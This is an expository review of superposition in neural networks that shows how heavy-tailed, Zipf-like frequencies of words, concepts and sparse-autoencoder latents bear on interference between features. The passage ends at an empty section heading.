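# Heavy-Tailed Feature Frequencies and Superposition in Neural Networks

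## Features, superposition and heavy-tailed frequencies

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Earlier researchers had speculated about it, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks and supplied much of the vocabulary that later work uses. Superposition works only because most properties are absent from most inputs, so how rarely each one occurs matters a great deal. These rates differ enormously in text and images. For example, the word "the" appears constantly in English prose, while the name of any particular minor poet almost never appears. In most of the networks where researchers first studied superposition, every property was equally rare.

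### Features as directions

A network handles each input, for example one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, as a series of lists of numbers. A list of m numbers, an activation vector, is a point in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "written in French" or "contains a dog's snout". The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, gives each feature i a direction w_i in that space and treats the activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions:

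h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n

Here x_i is the value of feature i on the input, and is zero when the feature is absent. Part of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (one of the m coordinates, in layers where single coordinates have a special role). They wrote with the last in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Assigning one direction to each feature is also a simplification. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities that language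 models represent along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions. Nobody knows how common such exceptions are.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Perpendicularity matters when a later part of the network reads a feature back. The simplest readout of feature i projects h onto w_i. If all directions have length one, the result is

x_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of (w_i · w_j) x_j

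The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with w_i. Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, because their overlap w_i · w_j is zero.

Far more directions fit in m dimensions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, the number grows exponentially with m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical bound to show that with many more unit vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least about 1/√m, which is 1/64 for m = 4,096. They note that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as anything more abstract, in a few thousand dimensions at most. A model that represents them all must therefore use some directions that overlap.

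### Why rarity makes interference tolerable

An overlap of 1/64 is small, but overlaps add up over all the features active on the same input. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, approximate the interference as random noise whose variance is proportional to the number of active features divided by m. The interference therefore depends on how many features are active together and hardly at all on how many exist. With 50 features of unit strength active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11, against a signal of 1. With 5,000 active, the error would be about 1.1, larger than the signal itself.

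Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in a single dimension. Feature 1 points in the positive direction and feature 2 in the negative, so the network stores h = x_1 − x_2. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability p, independently of the other. The decoder is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It recovers feature 1 from h and feature 2 from −h. This gives the right answer when at most one feature is present. When both are present, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the decoder misses both, so the total expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead used the whole dimension for feature 1 and always treated feature 2 as absent, the error would be p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a factor of fifty. Sharing gives the lower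 error for any p below one half.

The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of the same code leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. To a linear readout, the presence of either feature always looks like a negative amount of the other. In larger networks, a small negative bias before the ReLU can also remove weak positive interference, but it shrinks real signals too. No decoder can undo a collision, in which different inputs produce the same code. For example, three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane can be read perfectly one at a time, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, the same code as an empty input.

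The same arithmetic extends to two features of unequal frequency. If feature 1 is present with probability p_1 and feature 2, the rarer, with probability p_2, the expected loss is 2p_1p_2 from sharing and p_2 from dropping feature 2. Sharing is therefore better as long as the more common feature appears on fewer than half of all inputs, no matter how rare the other is. However, the rarer feature is lost in a larger fraction of its appearances. If p_1 = 0.1 and p_2 = 0.00001, the rare feature is lost in one of every ten of its appearances, because the common feature is also present that often, while the common feature is lost in one of every 100,000 of its own.

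When there are many features, a network of fixed width can also leave some out. Guo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two sources of loss. Omitting a feature adds a loss that depends on the feature's variance and is the same at every width, while representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, do not by themselves prove superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as a representation in which feature directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

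### Frequency, strength and importance

In discussions of sparsity, it is easy to confuse a feature's frequency, its strength and the activation density. Liu and colleagues separate frequency from strength by writing a feature's value as a product, x_i = u_i v_i. The factor u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. The probability p_i is the feature's frequency, and 1 − p_i is its sparsity. The factor v_i is the feature's strength on the inputs where it is active. In their experiments, every feature draws its strength from the same range, 0 to 2, while the frequencies differ. The activation density, E, is the sum of all the frequencies, which is the expected number of features active on one input.

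A property can be rare and still produce a strong response when it occurs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a direction in a small language model that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. When the response along this direction was barely above zero, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it exceeded 5, 98% were.

The third quantity is importance, I_i, the weight that the training loss puts on errors in reconstructing feature i. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a floppy-ear detector, which is very valuable in an image classifier that has to distinguish dog breeds. Importance and frequency are easy to confuse because they multiply. If a model always treats feature i as absent, the average loss from that feature is I_i times p_i times the mean of v_i², so doubling the frequency raises the loss as much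 as doubling the importance. Liu and colleagues treat frequency as a reflection of importance.

When features share space, a feature's frequency also determines how often it interferes with the others, while its importance does not. A common feature therefore interferes often even if it has little weight in the loss. This means that an experiment that varies importance at a fixed frequency cannot replace one that varies frequency. Guo and colleagues give all features equal importance and change only how often they occur.

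### Power laws and Zipf's law

Many quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value, but city sizes vary far more widely. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) reports that the tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. City sizes approximately follow a power law, meaning that the share of cities with population x is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α is positive. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α.

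Zipf's law is a power law for frequency by rank, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. For words, α is close to 1, so the second most common word is about half as frequent as the most common, and the tenth is about a tenth as frequent. When α is 0, all items are equally frequent, and larger values make frequency fall faster with rank. Exponents from different sources may not be directly comparable, because some describe frequency by rank and others describe how many items have a given frequency. A rank exponent of 1 corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the second form.

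Suppose a network receives inputs with 10,000 possible features, of which one is active on average (E = 1). Under Zipf's law with α = 1, the i-th most common feature has frequency 1/(9.79 i), where 9.79 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000.

| | Equal frequencies | Zipf's law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p_1, the most common feature | 0.0001 (1 input in 10,000) | 0.102 (about 1 in 10) |
| p_100 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.00102 (about 1 in 980) |
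| p_10,000, the rarest feature | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.0000102 (about 1 in 98,000) |
| Share of all activity due to the top 100 | 1% | 53% |

Average sparsity is the same in both columns, but almost every feature's frequency differs, with about 1,000 features more common under Zipf's law and about 9,000 rarer. If features occur independently, the expected number of pairs active together on one input is almost the same, 0.50 with equal frequencies and 0.49 with Zipfian ones. But pairs within the top 100 features account for 27% of these collisions under Zipf's law, compared with 0.01% under equal frequencies. A theory that uses only the average number of active features cannot account for these differences.

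In the Zipfian column, the 9,000 rarest features together still supply 24% of all activity, although none of them appears on more than about one input in 9,800. Here, "heavy-tailed" means that a few features are very common and many rare ones together supply a substantial share of the activity. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use the term in the same way for the words that a language model predicts. They contrast this with a two-class problem split 99 to 1, in which a model that neglects the rare class ignores only 1% of the data.

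In this literature, "heavy-tailed" can also describe the values of a single feature. Shi and colleagues report a result of Scherlis and colleagues about kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. In a simplified model, sharing dimensions can be beneficial when the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is present on 1% of inputs with strength 1 has a kurtosis of about 98. Every feature in a network can therefore have heavy-tailed values even if all the features are equally frequent. Zipf's law instead describes a heavy tail across features, in the distribution of their frequencies p_i.

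### Sparse autoencoders

In an artificial network the experimenter chooses the features and knows their frequencies, but in a trained language model the features are unknown. Inspecting neurons does not reveal them. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary's units, or latents. The model had 512 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was the Arabic-script direction. It would have been almost impossible to find by inspecting individual neurons, since even the neuron that tracked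 it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A latent may match a feature of the network closely or loosely, and some latents, called dead latents, stop activating altogether. How often latents fire is therefore only an indirect measure of feature frequencies.

### From equal to unequal frequencies

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, list three properties of the features in language data: there are more of them than the model has input dimensions, each is very rare, and they differ greatly in how often they occur. Assuming equal frequencies keeps the first two properties but removes the third. Elhage and colleagues defined their model so that each feature could have its own sparsity, but in most experiments they gave all features the same sparsity, which made the results much easier to reason about. They also wrote that superposition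 in the real world is "almost certainly non-uniform". Replacing equal frequencies with heavy-tailed ones could change which features a network represents, how much they interfere, the order in which it learns them, and which of them a sparse autoencoder can recover.

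## How unevenly words, objects and concepts occur in natural data

Linguists have counted words for about a century, and text still provides the most detailed evidence that some things occur much more often than others in natural data. The evidence for objects and concepts is newer and less detailed.

### Word frequencies

The simple form of Zipf's law exaggerates the differences among the very commonest words. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, uses a version by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which the frequency of the word at rank i is proportional to

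1/(i + β)^α

The exponent α is about 1 and the offset β is about 2.7, which makes the most common word 1.27 times as frequent as the second. Under the simple law it would be twice as frequent. Further down the list the offset hardly matters, and doubling the rank still roughly halves the frequency. Languages generally have distributions close to this one, including Meroitic, an extinct language that nobody has translated.

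The formula is only an approximation. When Piantadosi fitted it to the American National Corpus, a collection of American English, words of neighbouring rank tended to fall on the same side of the curve, even among the 25 most common words, and there were systematic errors for rare words. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* describes a sharper break in the books of Project Gutenberg, an online library, where the exponent is near 1 for common words but above 2 for rare ones.

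Such a break limits the share of the text that the rarest words can make up. If the exponent changes from 1 to 2 at rank 10,000, all the words beyond that rank, however many there are, make up about 9% of the text. With no break and a vocabulary of a million words, they would make up 32%.

### Testing for a power law

The usual evidence for Zipf's law is a roughly straight line on a graph of log frequency against log rank. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn that other distributions can produce such a line. Estimating the exponent from a fitted line is also risky. They drew 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 2.5, and straight lines fitted to the histogram gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.5.

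Even if all words were equally probable, some would occur more often by chance in any finite text, and sorting them by count would produce a falling curve that could be mistaken for a real pattern. Piantadosi avoids this by splitting the corpus at random into two halves and taking the ranks from one and the frequencies from the other. Equally probable words would then give a flat line.

Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure that works with the counts themselves. The analyst estimates the exponent and the minimum count above which the power law is supposed to hold. A goodness-of-fit test then gives a p-value, the probability that data from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the real data. If the p-value is above 0.1, the power law remains plausible, and the analyst compares it with rivals such as the lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows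 a bell curve.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, and ruled the law out for seven. It described only one case as truly convincing, the word counts in *Moby Dick*, where the test of fit gave a p-value of 0.49. The fitted exponent was 1.95 for the number of words with a given count, which corresponds to a rank exponent of about 1.05. But the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The fit also covers only words that occur at least seven times, about 3,000 of the novel's 18,855 distinct words, so it leaves out the rare words that matter most for a claim about heavy tails.

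In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law, each with one adjustable exponent, on 31,075 English texts. They made the test harder by fitting the whole range of word counts, down to words that occur once. The best version passed in about 40% of the texts, the next in 15%, and the third in almost none. Nearly half of the texts therefore fit none of the three.

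The exact form of the distribution does not matter for some purposes. Clauset and colleagues point out that a network engineer may only need to know that very large files are not negligible. Similarly, interference among features depends on how activity is split between common and rare features, and a lognormal that closely tracks a power law over the observed range gives almost the same split there. The choice between the two matters when someone extrapolates to features rarer than any that were counted.

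### Objects and concepts in image data

Some objects are far more common than others in the world, not just in photographs and descriptions. Clauset and colleagues tested a data set of sightings of 591 bird species from the 2003 North American Breeding Bird Survey. The average species had about 3,400 sightings and the most common had 138,705. A power law and a lognormal are both plausible fits for the 66 most frequently seen species.

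In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five training collections of captioned images, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. They took the concepts from 27 data sets used to evaluate models, and included object classes such as "goldfish", activities such as "brushing teeth", and nouns from captions. They searched the captions for each concept and used an image-tagging model to look for it in the pictures. They counted a pair only if the concept turned up in both, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no listed concept in common.

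In every collection, a few concepts were very common, and more than two-thirds were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the collection. Largely the same concepts were rare in each one. Correlations between the collections' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their creators had gathered and filtered the images differently. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this similarity to the web, the source of all five collections.

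The imbalance makes trained models less accurate on rare concepts. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised accuracy on it by about the same amount. On a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake", 40 models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

These counts show that the imbalance is large, but they are weaker evidence about its shape. Udandarao and colleagues describe the distribution as long-tailed without relying on a particular power law. Their list of concepts also depends on what evaluation designers found interesting. Several evaluation sets contain only bird species, car models or aircraft, so the list may include more rare concepts than a sample of everyday objects would. Even a rare concept can have many examples in a large collection. For example,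 a concept that appears in one pair per million appears 400 times in 400 million pairs.

### Mixing over a hidden variable

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, explain Zipf's law as a result of mixing. They define the energy of a word as the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare words have high energy. Zipf's law holds when a word picked at random from running text is about equally likely to have any energy within a wide range. A single word of energy E has probability e^(−E), so for this to hold, the number of different words near that energy has to grow as e^E.

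Most simple distributions lack this balance and produce only a narrow range of energies. An earlier version of the work, *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014), gives the example of a short sentence whose words have energies from 3.8 for "and" to 15.7 for "Zipf's", a difference of about five orders of magnitude in probability. By contrast, typical counts of heads in 100 coin tosses all have energies close to 3.

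A hidden variable can widen the range of frequencies by combining several narrow distributions with different averages. Aitchison and colleagues propose that, for words, this variable is the part of speech. English has few conjunctions, each very common, and many nouns, most of them rare. Differences between the averages of the parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in energy (negative log frequency). Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, reaches a related conclusion with a computational model in which the sizes of word classes and the specificity of word meanings produce a Zipfian distribution only in combination.

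Aitchison and colleagues report that word frequencies within a single part of speech do not obey Zipf's law, with the possible exception of verbs, whereas Piantadosi finds fairly Zipfian curves within nouns, prepositions and other classes. Much of the disagreement arises because Piantadosi lets the exponent and the offset differ from class to class, while Aitchison and colleagues look for an exponent of 1. Both findings are compatible with the 42% of the variance that part of speech leaves unexplained.

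Aitchison and colleagues extend the argument to observations with many elements, such as the pattern of activity across n neurons. If each neuron is either on or off, there are 2^n possible patterns, so the range of log ranks grows in proportion to n. For Zipf's law to hold, the spread of energies must also grow in proportion to n. It does when a hidden variable makes most elements more or less predictable together. Without a shared variable, the spread typically grows only as √n. Large gaps in the range of energies also cause deviations from Zipf's law, but narrow peaks do not.

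In recordings from 30 cells of the mouse retina, the hidden variable was the time since a flash of light. The cells' activity patterns followed Zipf's law over the whole recording, but less closely or not at all at any one time after the flash. Mixing over a hidden variable does not explain every case, however. Antibody sequences from zebrafish follow Zipf's law even among sequences of a single length, so mixing over lengths contributes little.

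The high-dimensional result concerns the frequencies of whole patterns, and the frequencies of single elements can be distributed quite differently. In a simple model from Aitchison and colleagues, a hidden variable z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and each element is then active with probability z. Every element has the same overall frequency, 0.25, but the patterns approximately follow Zipf's law. If the elements stand for features, all feature frequencies p_i are equal even though combinations of features are approximately Zipfian. A Zipfian distribution of inputs therefore doesn't show that the features have unequal frequencies.

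### Clusters on a random lattice

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) models all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional lattice. A bond joins two neighbouring inputs if the same rule gives the right output for both. Bonds do not join everything, because a language model needs different rules for writing sonnets and for writing Python code. Brill treats the bonds as random because the format of the input has no particular relation to the structure of the world. Inputs linked by chains of bonds form clusters, and each cluster amounts to a separate subtask.

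Percolation theory, the study of such random clusters, predicts that the distribution of cluster sizes changes sharply when the fraction of bonds reaches a critical threshold. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s per lattice point falls as s^(−τ), where τ is 5/2 in six or more dimensions. Below the threshold, the same power law holds up to a cutoff size, beyond which clusters become exponentially rare. Above the threshold, a single cluster contains most of the data.

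*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) connects the clusters to features. Context features identify which cluster an input belongs to, and component features give its position within that cluster. A context feature's frequency is therefore its cluster's share of the data. Near or below the threshold, there are many context features with very unequal frequencies, while far above it there are none.

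The exponent is less certain than the power law itself. If each cluster counts once, the number of clusters of at least size s falls as s^(−(τ−1)), and cluster size falls with rank k as k^(−2/3). Brill instead derives k^(−1/(τ−2)), which is 1/k², by taking the rank from the probability that a random point lies in a cluster of size s or larger. This gives large clusters extra weight. With 10,000 clusters, the hundred largest would hold about 18% of the data if size falls as k^(−2/3), and 99% if it falls as 1/k². The exponent for words, 1, lies between these values and gives 53%.

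The model does not require real data to lie near the threshold. Brill suggests that people select data sets from which learning is feasible, because there is almost nothing to generalise far below the threshold and learning is very slow far above it. Brill uses simulated clusters in the experiments and leaves the search for such clusters in natural data to later work. In *On Extending NLP Techniques from the Categorical to the Latent Space*, Hare, Chen and colleagues (2020) represented each sentence by the average of its word embeddings, grouped similar sentences, and found that group sizes followed a power law. This is weak support for the lattice model, since the grouping method partly determines where one group ends and another begins.

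### From words to features

The way a text is divided can produce a Zipfian curve, whatever the text means. Random typing that includes the space bar produces "words" that roughly follow Zipf's law, because there are few short strings and many long ones. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, use three statistical tests to show that real texts differ from random ones. Still, Piantadosi gets a near-Zipfian curve from real text by treating the letter "e" as the boundary between words.

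Better evidence about features comes from cases in which frequency follows meaning. Piantadosi reviews several:

- Words for the same basic meanings have similar relative frequencies across 17 languages from six families.
- In English, Russian and Italian, the frequency of a number word falls roughly as the square of the number, so "six" is about a ninth as common as "two".
- The names of months, planets and chemical elements have near-Zipfian frequencies, although nature largely fixes what there is to name.
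- When 25 people wrote stories about eight invented creatures, the frequencies of the creatures' names also fell off approximately as a power law, although the instructions gave none of them a special role.

Some of these sets have so few items that a curve with two adjustable parameters fits them easily. The sets are therefore better evidence that meanings differ in frequency than that their frequencies follow a power law.

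Zipf's law can also hold for units more abstract than word forms. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, studied long literary texts in four languages and found a power law over several orders of magnitude, both before and after combining forms such as "runs" and "ran" under one dictionary entry. However, broader features could have much more even frequencies. Suppose that 10,000 words follow Zipf's law and that each of 100 features covers 100 of them, chosen at random. The most common word is 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, but the most common feature is only a few tens of times as frequent as the rarest feature.

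Splitting words by meaning also changes the distribution. Zipf proposed that common words tend to have more meanings, and *Zipf's laws of meaning in Catalan* (Català, Baixeries and colleagues, 2021) supports his laws of meaning for that language. A network with separate features for a river bank and a bank that lends money divides the frequency of the word "bank" between them.

Word frequencies add up to 1 because each position in a text holds one word, but feature frequencies can add up to more, since a word can be a noun, in French and part of a legal contract all at once. The activation density E can therefore be far above 1, and some features may be active on most inputs. Frequencies also depend on the subject. In Piantadosi's example, "Dallas" is more likely in a discussion of Lyndon Johnson than in one of Carl Sagan. Features for Dallas and for Johnson could both be rare overall but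 often active together, so they could interfere far more than you would expect from their separate frequencies.

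## How often features fire inside language models

Counts of words and concepts describe a network's input. To estimate how often features occur inside the network, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations, run the network and SAE on a sample of text, and count the tokens on which each latent fires. Ranking the latents from most to least frequent gives a curve like the one for words. The frequencies are very uneven, and some of the curves come close to Zipf's law. However, an SAE's design and training also affect how often its latents fire, so part of the curve's shape may come from the SAE rather than the network.

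### Zipf's law for latents

In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) fitted Mandelbrot's version of Zipf's law to the ranked firing frequencies of latents in public SAEs. OpenAI researchers had trained these SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. The fitted exponent α is about 1.0, as for words, and the offset β is about 6.8, compared with 2.7 for words. R² is 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fire considerably less often than the curve predicts.

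On the fitted curve, the latent at rank 10,000 is about 94 times rarer than the latent at rank 100:

(10,000 + 6.8) / (100 + 6.8) = 93.7

Without the offset, the ratio would be 100. The offset matters much more at the top of the frequency ranking, where the most common latent is about 14 times as frequent as the hundredth, rather than 100 times as the simple form of Zipf's law predicts.

Some flattening at the top is unavoidable because these are TopK SAEs. They keep the k strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so the latents' frequencies add up to k. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents and k is 32. Under the simple law with an exponent of 1, the most common latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token, which is impossible. With an offset of 6.8, that latent fires on 49% of tokens. The latent at rank 100 fires on 3.6%, and the latent at rank 10,000 fires on 0.038%,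 or about one in 2,600.

The experimenter chooses k and the dictionary size, which together fix the average frequency regardless of the network. In this example it is 32/32,768, or about 0.1%. The activation density E of the latents equals k, so it is not an estimate of how many features the network has active at once. Only the shape of the curve can carry information about the network.

### Other dictionaries, other slopes

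Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. The curve of frequency against rank followed a power law in the middle, with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20, and dropped sharply in the tail. The fits were looser than Ayonrinde's, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887. Ranking the latents by mean squared activation, which depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often, gave slightly higher exponents, from 1.03 to 1.27.

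The curves are much flatter in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 and found exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. The table shows the ratio each exponent implies between the frequencies at those two ranks.

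| SAEs | Exponent | How many times rarer rank 10,000 is than rank 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde, GPT-2 small | 1.0, with offset 6.8 | 94 |
| Peter and Søgaard, Gemma 2 2B, three sizes | 1.00 to 1.20 | 100 to 250 |
| Michaud and colleagues, Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | 0.74 | 30 |
| Michaud and colleagues, Gemma Scope, about 32,000 latents | 0.57 | 14 |

For the Gemma models alone, the ratio ranges from 14 to 250. The SAEs differ in type, in amount of training, and probably in the layer they were trained on, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Still, given this variation, an exponent of 1 cannot be treated as an established constant of language models.

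A high R² is also weaker evidence for Zipf's law than it looks, because other distributions can fit the same curve, as they can for word frequencies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the GPT-2 SAEs, describes the logarithm of latent frequency as approximately Gaussian, which makes the frequencies themselves approximately lognormal. The two distributions differ most among rare latents. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, each tenfold range of frequency contains ten times as many latents as the range above it, down to the rarest, whereas under a lognormal the number per range rises to a peak and then declines. A lognormal curve therefore bends downwards at high ranks, so an apparent shortage of rare latents relative to Zipf's law may mean that the frequencies follow a different distribution.

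Latents of search models also have roughly Zipfian frequencies. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied dense retrievers, language models that turn queries and documents into vectors and match them by similarity. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on general web text and then treated the latents as a vocabulary. The latents of one retriever had an approximately Zipfian distribution over a large collection of search documents, with a group of very common latents at the top and then a gentler slope than words have. Clavié and colleagues then ranked documents with BM25, a classical formula that gives rare terms more weight. For two of the three retrievers, this worked better on average than the model's own scoring. This shows that common latents behave rather like "the" and rare ones like informative words, but BM25 can work well without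 any particular exponent.

For images, Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, report exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven data sets and call the latents more heavy-tailed than language. In the sense used here, the latents are less heavy-tailed than language, because a larger exponent means that rare latents account for less of the activity. They also measured frequency as the share of images in which a latent appears at least once, which is not comparable with a share of tokens.

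### The missing tail

In the example with 32,768 latents, those beyond rank 20,000 make up 39% of the dictionary but would supply only about 6% of all activity on the fitted curve. If their activity falls below the fitted curve, total interference changes little, but the shortfall matters a great deal for estimating how many features a network has.

The network may contain few features that rare. Word frequencies in Project Gutenberg books also fall more steeply among rare words, so a bend in the latent curve could come from the text. Ayonrinde attributes the bend to training instead. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates, so it stays less useful than competing latents and fires even less. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter of the dictionary and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts.

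The number of dead latents can depend heavily on how the autoencoder is trained. The later version of OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without remedies, up to 90% of latents died. Starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss, prevented most of these deaths. With both changes, only 7% were dead even in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Better training can therefore fill in much of the tail without any change to the language model.

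Larger dictionaries make the shortage of training worse. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. A dictionary ten times as large needs about four times as many tokens, so with the same k, the average latent gets about 40% as many updates. They note that this trend must eventually break, because the training signal per latent would otherwise approach zero.

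A small sample can also produce a false drop. Peter and Søgaard counted firings on 100,000 tokens. In their largest dictionary, with 256 latents active per token, the rarest latent on a Zipf curve with an exponent of 1 would fire 30 to 40 times, so chance would not explain a sharp fall if firings were independent. But 100,000 tokens is only about 200 passages of 512 tokens, and a latent for a subject that none of those passages mentions would not fire at all.

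Even latents that do fire may not correspond to individual features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off unstable latents also did less damage to the reconstruction and to the network's predictions than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many were switched off to make up for their lower frequency.

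Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and that region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents covered. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the region is real and that each SAE divides it up differently. If so, we can learn something about the network from the total activity in that region, but the frequency of any one unstable latent depends partly on the seed.

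Training the dictionary for longer, with the network, text and dictionary size unchanged, could show whether the network really has few rare features or whether some latents received too little training. The bend should settle at a fixed frequency if it reflects the network, but move towards rarer latents if it comes from too little training. The new latents would also have to recur across seeds, because an extra loss can keep a latent active even if it doesn't represent a feature.

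### Common features that split

A larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions, so several latents may split a property that one latent covered in a smaller dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give an example from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. A latent that promotes next tokens beginning with C fires on 14% of tokens, while one that promotes next tokens beginning with "cu" fires on 0.6%.

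The effect of splitting on the slope depends on how many latents each feature splits into. Suppose that features follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, and that each of the 100 most common splits into ten equally frequent latents that never fire together. The top of the curve becomes flat, since the first ten latents now have the same frequency. But the latent at rank 100 still fires 91 times as often as the one at rank 10,000, compared with 100 times without splitting. If each of the 100 features splits into a hundred latents instead, the ratio falls to about 50. This is still well above the ratios of 30 and 14 in Gemma Scope, so splitting among the most common features alone would have to be extreme to produce such flat curves from Zipfian features.

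The comparisons between dictionary sizes are consistent with this account. Peter and Søgaard found slightly flatter slopes in larger dictionaries, and the larger of the two Gemma Scope dictionaries also had the flatter slope. These results don't prove the account, because larger dictionaries also capture rarer features and train each feature less, which changes the curve in other ways.

Michaud and colleagues name three processes that could make latent frequencies differ from feature frequencies:

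- In absorption, a general latent stops firing where a more specific one takes over, so its count is too low. A latent for words beginning with S might stay silent on "short" because another latent already covers that word.
- A latent can respond to a combination of features, such as "red triangle", and the combination is rarer than either part.
- Many latents can share out a feature that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle, with each covering a small stretch.

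They also try to estimate feature frequencies without an SAE, using a method they call highly speculative. If a language model's features are units it acquires one by one, in order of frequency, as it grows, then we can infer how quickly the frequencies fall from how quickly models improve with size. Two published estimates of that rate of improvement imply frequency exponents of 1.07 and 1.34, which are steeper than the Gemma Scope slopes. The difference could come from the SAEs or from the assumption that features are such units.

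### Very frequent latents

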